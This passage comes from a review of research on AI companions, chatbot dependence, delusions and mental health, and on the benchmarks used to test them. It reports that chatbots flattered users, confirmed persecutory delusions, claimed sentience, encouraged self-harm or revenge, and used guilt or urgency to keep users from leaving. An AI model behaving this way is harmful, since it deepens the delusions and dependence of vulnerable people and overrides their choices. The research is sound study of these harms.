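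The 743 people who did not return are a bigger problem. Only 37% of the original sample came back, mainly because about 60% were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. People leave such sites for many ordinary reasons, but those who returned had been less happy and lighter users at the start than those who did not. Happy heavy users were therefore the least likely to return, and their absence could make heavy use look more harmful than it is.

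Dropout also makes simple averages misleading. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. Comparing these averages doesn't establish a decline, because the first covers everyone and the second covers only the less happy group that returned.

The researchers used each person's first answers to estimate how likely that person was to return, then adjusted the results accordingly. This standard correction cannot account for anything that happened later. If some people had a breakdown seven months in and stopped answering surveys, their first answers would not show it.

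### Which came first?

Reverse causation means the supposed effect is really the cause. If lonely people seek out AI companions, companion users will be lonelier than other people even if the companions do them good. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of Character.AI users, in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. The researchers surveyed those users only once, so the finding cannot support the headline's suggestion that companions worsen loneliness rather than attract lonely people.

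Causes come before effects, so measuring the same people repeatedly helps researchers tell them apart. Suppose two groups are equally lonely in January, but only one uses AI companions. If that group is lonelier than the other by April, the use came before the extra loneliness. Researchers can also compare people who use companions equally in January and see whether the lonelier ones use them more by April. Both patterns can appear in the same data, which would suggest that companion use and loneliness increase each other.

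Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked for both patterns among more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

Folk and Dunn found evidence for each direction, but with different measures. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation more than a lasting sense of having people around. One of the two results could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution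 because their analyses were exploratory.

Even when chatbot use clearly comes before isolation, a third factor may have caused both. Losing a job, for example, could lead someone first to talk to a chatbot and later to feel isolated. Researchers can adjust for job loss if they ask about it, but they can't ask about every possible cause.

### What chat logs add

Chat logs contain what people wrote, while survey answers depend on what they remember and are willing to admit. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One of the researchers who first studied it described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

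*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of more than 3 million conversations alongside the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues. The researchers used automated classifiers so that nobody at OpenAI had to read the conversations. Each classifier is a language model that checks a conversation for one feature, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, defined as anyone who had been among the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day.

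Even among the heaviest users, a small minority accounted for much of the emotional use. For most of about 6,000 heavy users, a typical classifier for emotional use flagged fewer than 1% of their conversations. The rate was much higher in the top tenth, and for a few people it exceeded half. A trial that recruits a thousand ordinary adults may include hardly anyone like this, and its averages would hide any it did include.

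The team also followed heavy users for up to three months. For most, the emotional content of their conversations stayed level or declined, but it rose for a small group. OpenAI had too little information about these people for Phang and colleagues to tell whether the assistant's behaviour or events in their lives had caused the rise.

### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how common these problems are. In a given week, about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

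*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time. The attachment estimate is therefore 0.15% of 800 million, or 1.2 million people a week.

That number is less certain than it looks, because a detector for something rare can produce many false alarms even if it classifies nearly everyone correctly. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 users are attached. A detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900 will report 150, or 0.15%. It classifies more than 99.9% of users correctly, yet almost half of the people it flags are not attached. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

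A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total is still 1.2 million if the same people are attached every week, but it could be several times higher if many of them recover and others take their place.

Some people already in crisis talk to ChatGPT about it, so none of these estimates is a count of people ChatGPT has harmed.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

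In a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. In some of these conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them their evidence was "CONFIRMED".

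About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly for personal advice.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

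Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false positives could also make the figures too high. The researchers validated their classifier, itself a version of Claude, against human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level. A classifier that rated moderate cases as severe would pass that test, and such errors could greatly change the estimate for something this rare.

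Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. They could not see whether someone who asked for a script for a text message did so once or every day for a year, so the study can't detect harm that comes from repetition. Its results are also hard to compare with OpenAI's estimates, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

In a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of conversations with such potential also rose in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in Claude could explain the rise, but so could changes in who uses it or who gives feedback.

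### Logs from people with delusions

Large samples contain few severe cases, and the privacy methods that make such studies possible prevent researchers from reading those cases closely. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected the full chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came from a support group. The team read some of the 391,562 messages and used a language model to label all of them for 28 features.

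The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They often rephrased what the user had said and claimed it had grand implications. They presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. One user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and then seeking retribution with her beside him.

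Messages of romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Claims of sentience predicted conversations more than 50% longer. These behaviours may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also prompt more of them. Researchers cannot use logs to separate these explanations, but they could run a trial that varies the chatbot's behaviour.

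The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that sycophancy was more common in these logs than in those of people who came to no harm. The team also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why delusions appear in all 19.

The counts are also approximate, because the language model's labels matched the researchers' 77.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, a third and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since elsewhere the paper gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

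The logs show how such conversations develop. In them, widely used chatbots affirmed delusions over many weeks and sometimes responded dangerously in a crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

### When a company changes the companion

Sometimes a company changes a product so suddenly that the result resembles an experiment. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's maker, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

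*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared Reddit posts by Replika users from before and after the removal. Earlier studies had found distress among users of AI companions, but could not rule out that distressed people were more likely to use them. The timing of the removal depended on a regulator and a company rather than on how users felt, so a jump in distress straight afterward is good evidence that the removal caused it.

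After the change to Replika, posts became sadder and contained more language associated with poor mental health. In his 2026 review, De Freitas describes a later version of this research that also covered OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. Both changes provoked a backlash, but reactions typical of losing someone were stronger among Replika users. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

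Surveys of users help explain the difference. Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as less close than any of their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. The closeness survey in the 2024 paper had 101 participants, recruited from Reddit forums about Replika, so typical users may be less devoted.

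The same problem affects the posts. When an upsetting change brings upset people to a forum, posts can become sadder because different people are writing, even if nobody's mental health has changed much. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports more than 80,000 posts about the end of a relationship with an AI companion in just five Reddit communities. The experience is therefore far from rare, but the number of posts is not the number of people affected, since one grieving person can write many.

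Many people had grown fond of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI withdrew it in 2025, restored it for paying users after an outcry, and retired it permanently on 13 February 2026 with two weeks' notice, The Guardian reported. Users told the newspaper that newer models lacked its emotion.

It is harder to say whether these users missed a familiar personality or missed being agreed with. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less sycophantic and, in the words of *Helping people when they need it most*, better at "avoiding unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who avoid losing a companion completely in an update by giving the new model instructions on how to behave, or by moving the companion to another company's product.

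Comparing the two withdrawals might suggest whether advance notice makes the loss easier for users, which would help anyone writing a discontinuation plan. But by 2026 the remaining users were mostly people who had paid to keep GPT-4o, and they were probably more attached to it than the average user in 2025.

These events are strong evidence that people become attached and that a company can hurt them by changing its product. But they only weakly suggest that the attachment was bad for them, because people also grieve for relationships that did them good.

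### Testing how apps say goodbye

Most trials use a chatbot that the researchers configured themselves, whereas audits test products that companies sell. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with an AI companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

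| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a well-being app, lowers it to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming that the companion would suffer and describing it grabbing the user by the arm.

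The differences between apps show that such replies are avoidable, but not that the companies wrote them deliberately. The replies may come from training that rewards long conversations, or from the characters, which users create on some of these apps. The audit also can't show how often real users receive these replies. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, although the share was over half among the longest conversations.

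The team tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. People who received a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

The paper describes this as an increase of up to 14 times, though it amounts to less than a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, with no sign that they stayed out of enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes, so the experiment may understate the effect of "Please don't leave, I need you!" on someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

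### Lawsuits and case reports

The most serious alleged harms have come to light mainly through doctors, journalists and courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*, a court has since brought together a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT in a single California proceeding.

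Moore and colleagues also report that in December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter shows official concern but adds no new evidence about cause.

A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and lawyers choose the cases they are most likely to win and the quotations that best support them. Lawsuits can still produce evidence that researchers rarely get, because courts can order companies to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents. But a civil court decides whether a product more likely than not contributed to one person's harm, not how much it raises the risk for users in general. A settlement may leave both questions unanswered.

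Doctors' reports are less selective, but they have similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed study of one patient's delusions and a review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The chatbot's role is uncertain because becoming psychotic may lead someone to talk to a chatbot obsessively.

In an individual case, the evidence that a chatbot caused harm is stronger if the person was well beforehand, the chat log shows that the chatbot introduced an idea the person later came to believe, and the belief faded when they stopped using the chatbot. It is stronger still if the belief returned when they resumed. It is weaker if the person already held the belief and the chatbot only repeated it, although the repetition may have made things worse.

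Even a convincing case doesn't show how common the harm is. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have a first psychotic episode in any year for reasons unrelated to AI, and the logs of those who had been talking to it beforehand might look alarming. A collection of cases therefore can't show whether chatbots have made psychosis more common. Researchers can use cases to decide what to look for in larger studies, and cases can justify fixing a dangerous reply before anyone knows how many people it has harmed.

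## Who is most at risk?

An assistant can seriously harm a small share of its users without moving the average. Suppose 5% of users lose 0.5 SD of well-being and the other 95% gain 0.03 SD. The average change is

(0.05 × −0.5) + (0.95 × 0.03) = +0.0035 SD

A trial would find no effect, yet in a product with 100 million users, 5 million people would be considerably worse off. The spread of scores would not reveal them either, since it would grow by less than 1% if the loss affected happy and unhappy users alike. Even researchers who knew in advance whom to watch would need a large trial. If they split 2,000 people equally between the assistant and a control group, each group would include about 50 of the people at risk, and the trial would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the loss.

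In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The researchers sorted people by what happened during the month, so nobody could have identified this group on the first day. Protecting people in advance requires earlier signs of risk.

### Loneliness and attachment style

Most research on susceptibility consists of one-off surveys. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 papers on dependence. Of these, 19 measured correlations at a single point in time, one followed people over time, and one was an experiment.

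Loneliness comes up often in this research, but not for every kind of problem. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) sorts users' own stories of addiction into escapist roleplay, companionship and the endless pursuit of answers. Loneliness was a common factor in the companionship stories. Someone who stays up late asking a chatbot questions may not be lonely.

Lonely people may also have the most to gain. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with weaker human ties. Among the companionship users, however, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a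 large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. It also cites research in which intensive use and weak support from other people were each associated with lower well-being. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that loneliness increases both the potential benefits and the potential harms of using AI for companionship.

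One possible reason is that people who want company see the software as more like a person. De Freitas notes in his review that in Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, participants with a stronger desire to connect saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives.

Attachment style describes how people behave in close relationships. According to *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), psychologists usually measure it in adults on two dimensions: anxiety, which includes fear of abandonment, and avoidance, or discomfort with closeness. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, lonely people and anxiously attached people were more likely to find a chatbot easier to deal with than a person. But they did not use chatbots more often or take more comfort from them, so a company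 could not find them by looking for frequent users.

### Sorting users into profiles

Some researchers group users into types instead of testing one characteristic at a time. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted 404 users of companion chatbots into seven profiles and found that similar patterns of use could go with markedly different outcomes. For example, one profile of moderate users was well adjusted and another was lonely. But the researchers used loneliness to form the profiles, so the profiles were bound to differ somewhat in loneliness.

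In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed Banks's survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. The study grouped people by how useful and enriching they found the AI, how close to it and in tune with it they felt, and how capable of feeling they thought it was. It left loneliness out of the grouping and compared it across the five resulting profiles afterwards. The table shows each profile's average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7.

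| Profile | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Sense of connection from using it | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, so a close bond with an AI is not necessarily a sign of isolation. Even these users did not firmly believe that the AI could feel; their average score on this question was 3.94.

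But the intimate-bonded profile contains only about 30 people, and chance could explain the difference in loneliness between them and the two largest profiles. A person's profile accounted for 34% of the variation in the sense of connection but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The intimate-bonded users also gave near-perfect ratings (6.95 out of 7) to both the usefulness of the AI and how enriching it was, so some of them may be people who rate most things favourably. And because the survey covered only current users, it left out anyone who had quit because a companion made them miserable.

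Six profiles scored better than five on two of the usual statistical criteria, but Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups. That choice is reasonable for describing users, but a company should be wary of basing protections on groups whose number is partly a matter of judgement.

### Existing mental illness

The clearest warning concerns people with severe mental illness. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 Danish patients' records, which identified the 38 psychiatric patients mentioned earlier whom chatbots may have harmed. According to PsyPost, the researchers searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38 cases.

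Those 38 people make up 0.07% of all the patients but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither percentage is an estimate of risk, because staff don't record most chatbot use and are probably more likely to record it when something has gone wrong. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as trying to understand their symptoms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, still urges caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, because chatbots tend to validate what users already believe. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected support that reasoning.

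### Early signs of problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) tested whether people's reasons for using AI predict problematic use a year later, meaning use that they find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. The researchers surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. At the end of the experiment, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escape from stress, company, entertainment and practical help. A year later, they rated ten statements about problematic use.

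All four motives predicted problematic use, and none clearly mattered more than the others. People who gave any weight to escape as a motive scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than people who gave it none, and the same was true of companionship.

Personal characteristics predicted much less. Of the nine that the researchers tested, including gender, impulsivity and mental health, only age had a detectable link to problematic use. Loneliness at the start had a correlation of 0.03 with problematic use about 14 months later, while loneliness in the final survey had a correlation of 0.29. That might mean loneliness and problematic use develop together. But with 114 people, the true correlation for early loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.21. Suh and colleagues call their results on personal characteristics inconclusive.

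What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Emotional use statistically accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. This is plausible, since someone can write code with an assistant all day without having a problem. But the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first. The two measures also overlap, so part of the link may be one behaviour counted twice. Using AI "to manage my feelings" counted as emotional use, and the scale for problematic use was designed to cover turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

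Few participants had a serious problem. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The 35 people who did not return for the final survey were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% compared with 47%). The study is therefore better evidence about mild differences among people who are coping than about people with serious problems.

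Older participants in the Suh study reported more problematic use, which also seems to conflict with other research. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* reports that younger people use chatbots more and take more comfort from them. In the survey that opened the Kirk trial, the odds of having used AI for company or emotional support fell by about 2% with each year of age, making them roughly 45% lower at 50 than at 20. These findings may be compatible if young people are more likely to start but older people who start find it harder to stop. The Suh study can't test this well because only three of its participants were under 26.

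### Groups found after the fact

Comparing many groups of users carries the same risk of false positives as testing many measures. Suppose a trial records ten yes-or-no facts about each participant, such as whether they live alone, and the assistant affects nobody. Grouping participants by two facts at a time produces 180 overlapping groups, such as young people who live alone. By the usual 5% standard, about nine of these groups will appear to have been helped or harmed by chance, and researchers will be able to think of a plausible reason for each result.

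Diel and colleagues cite a study that linked dependence on AI to being male, studying science, exercising and sleeping regularly, and living in a region with low employment. Some of these links may be real, but testing many factors also tends to produce a list like this. Suh and colleagues also found a possible false positive. Escape motives and frequent use appeared to interact, and the result narrowly passed their statistical test. It disappeared when they repeated the analysis using people's rank order instead of their raw scores, and they did not rely on it.

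Preregistering the groups and testing the result again on new people both guard against this. Researchers also need to test the difference between groups directly. If an assistant has a detectable effect on lonely people and no detectable effect on others, the two effects may still be about the same size, especially if one group is much smaller.

### Children and adolescents

Many minors already use these products. Use of AI companions among American teenagers is as high as 70%, according to a figure from the charity Common Sense Media that Kirk and colleagues cite. About one in five American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to research that Suh and colleagues cite.

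The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, summarised by Diel and colleagues, that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape from problems helped explain the link, which suggests that unhappy teenagers turn to AI to cope. However, two surveys could miss a harm that takes years to develop.

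Other studies in the review fit that interpretation. Danish high-school students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than other students, and they tended to turn to chatbots when they felt low. In an analysis of teenagers' forum posts about Character.AI, some of the teenagers described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and relapses after trying to stop. Like case reports, these posts don't show how common such problems are.

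Children might also be harmed in a way that adults are not. A teenager who prefers talking to a chatbot may get less practice at handling new social situations. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which young children applied what they had learned from human-like technology to their interactions with people. Nobody yet knows whether this does lasting damage. Social skills normally improve with age, so comparing a child's scores before and after using an assistant would not be enough to find out. Researchers would also need to know how much the scores would have improved without it.

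A randomised trial could provide that comparison, but the Kirk, Ibrahim and Luettgau trials all recruited only adults. Diel and colleagues point out that randomised trials are often unethical for studying harm. Few ethics committees would let researchers give 14-year-olds a companion they suspect causes dependence. Trials with minors also usually need a parent's consent, which would tend to exclude teenagers who hide their use from their parents. And if a product has an age limit, researchers can't easily recruit users below it. Researchers could more easily justify a trial that gave a plainer assistant to teenagers who already use a warm one, since the change might do them good.

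### Is vulnerability a trait or a condition?

If vulnerability is a lasting trait, a company can try to identify vulnerable people and give them extra protection. But if a product, a bereavement or a difficult month can make anyone vulnerable, the company should make its product safer for everybody and watch for changes in how people use it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody is immune to mistaking an AI for something human, though they also want research on which people are more susceptible.

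Some evidence supports the trait view. In the Suh study, people's motives for using AI were fairly stable over the year, with a correlation of 0.75. The 2024 experiment asked some participants to use AI for emotional purposes for five weeks, and a year later they showed no more problematic use than the others. That comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a smaller lasting effect.

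Other evidence favours the view that vulnerability is a condition that can change over time. Sycophantic assistants made a general sample of adults, not selected for fragility, less satisfied with their social lives. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. People's mental health also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. By the end of the Suh study, 77 of the 114 participants reported a mental health condition, including 25 who had not reported one at the start. A company that asked about mental health only at sign-up would have missed those 25.

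Suh and colleagues therefore suggest watching for a drift towards emotional use instead of screening people when they join. That is sensible, but they did not measure emotional use at the start, so they have not shown that such a drift happens or that it comes before the problem.

The two views are compatible, because some people can be at higher risk while most of the harm happens to everyone else. Suppose that 100 of a product's 1,000 users are lonely and 4% of them come to harm, compared with 1% of the rest. Four lonely users and nine others are harmed, so protecting only the lonely users would miss nine of the 13 cases. Barring lonely users from the product would prevent four cases but shut out 96 people who would not have been harmed, including some who might have benefited most. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people tend to underestimate how much a companion will ease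 their loneliness, so those shut out might not realize how much it could have helped them.

How widely a company applies a protection should depend on how much users lose by it. Most users lose little if an assistant stops claiming to be hurt when people leave, so a company can make that change for everyone without first working out who is vulnerable. Taking an AI companion away from someone because they are lonely or ill requires much better evidence that people like them are worse off with it, which surveys taken at a single moment can't provide.

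## Can simulated users and automated tests stand in for people?

A trial as large as Kirk and colleagues' involves about 40,000 conversations of five to ten minutes each. Paying people $20 an hour would cost about $100,000, and a developer would need another month to repeat the trial for each new model. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that gave people with delusions an assistant likely to agree with them.

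Many researchers therefore replace the person with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in a test conversation. They can run thousands of these conversations in a day without putting participants at risk. But they can't measure loneliness or dependence this way, because no real person takes part.

### How an automated conversation test works

1. The testers write a persona, which describes the user. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, combine one of six topics, such as career or family, with one of seven vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment.
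2. They choose a scenario, such as asking for help with burnout.
3. A language model receives both and writes the user's first message.
4. The assistant replies, the simulated user answers, and they continue for a fixed number of turns.
5. Another language model, the grader, reads each reply and decides whether it shows a behaviour the testers have defined, such as claiming to have had a childhood.
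6. A program turns the grader's decisions into a score, often the percentage of replies that show the behaviour.

Simulated users don't always follow their instructions, so some teams check their messages too. In the test by Kwok and colleagues, a message must reveal as much as the testers intended, sound natural and avoid naming the hidden vulnerability. The simulated user gets up to 12 attempts.

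### Human-like behaviour over five turns

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind called AnthroBench. It covers 14 human-like behaviours, including claiming to have feelings, a body or a personal history, and showing the user empathy or validation. The team wrote 120 opening questions and adapted each to eight scenarios, which gave 960 conversations per assistant. In one, a burnt-out user recalls how easy life used to be and asks what the assistant enjoyed doing as a child. Models from three companies graded the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them detected it.

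The four assistants tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Each validated the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of its replies. Human-like behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth replies, so a test of opening replies would have missed these. This pattern could occur even if assistants did not become more human-like as a conversation went on. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply, 76% of its first appearances would still come after the first reply. The team also found that one human-like reply made another more likely in the next turn. That is better evidence that assistants become more human-like during a conversation, although some topics may invite such replies throughout.

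To check the test against human judgment, the team randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first was told to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. People rated the first 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, and they were more likely to describe the first in words that suit a person.

AnthroBench scores are therefore some evidence of how human an assistant will seem. But the check compared two extreme versions of one model, so it does not show that people would notice the smaller differences between rival products. It also did not measure loneliness, dependence or any other harm.

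### Companionship and delusions

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether models encourage companionship or maintain boundaries. All four models tested, including o3-mini and Claude-4, encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. The prompts are fixed, so the test does not vary what the user has disclosed earlier.

Earlier disclosures affect an assistant's replies. Kwok and colleagues gave assistants comparable messages after different conversations, some mostly small talk and others full of painful disclosures. The replies differed, particularly in whether the assistant accepted or challenged the user's view. The differences depended more on how much deep disclosure had built up than on its order or any single moment, and they lasted for several turns after the user went back to lighter subjects. Testers who start every conversation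 afresh may therefore misjudge how an assistant treats someone who has been confiding in it.

To study delusions, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users. Other models wrote a new reply to each user message in 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had suffered psychological harm. The table gives results for some of these models.

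| Source of replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

The team chose excerpts in which the original chatbots had behaved badly, so the original replies are not a fair baseline. GPT-4o, which wrote most of them, did much better on a second run. A fairer comparison, between GPT-5.4 and the second run of GPT-4o, still shows a large improvement in delusional behaviour.

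Newer and larger models were not always better. Behaviours that build a relationship, such as expressing romantic interest, appeared in 27.0% of replies from Claude Opus 4.7 but only 13.6% from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy score, so a developer that looked only at sycophancy would have picked it. But it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

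Longer histories made matters worse. When the team added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

When a test replays real logs, the person in the log cannot respond to the new reply. Their next message still answers what the old chatbot wrote, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the course of the conversation.

The software that researchers test may also differ from the product people use. Most automated tests reach a model through its API, a connection meant for programmers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns between a simulated user and two versions of ChatGPT. In half, research assistants pasted each message into the ordinary chat page by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the chat page, while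 ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. API tests alone would have exaggerated the improvement from one version to the next. When the team retested the same API two months later, the behaviour had reversed.

### Do manipulative replies change people's minds?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted manipulative replies and measured what happened to the people who received them. The Google DeepMind-led team ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

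About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side of a question. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. With half of these people, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. With the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay.

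In the policy experiments, an automated grader checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics. The outcome percentages below come from the paper's counts of participants.

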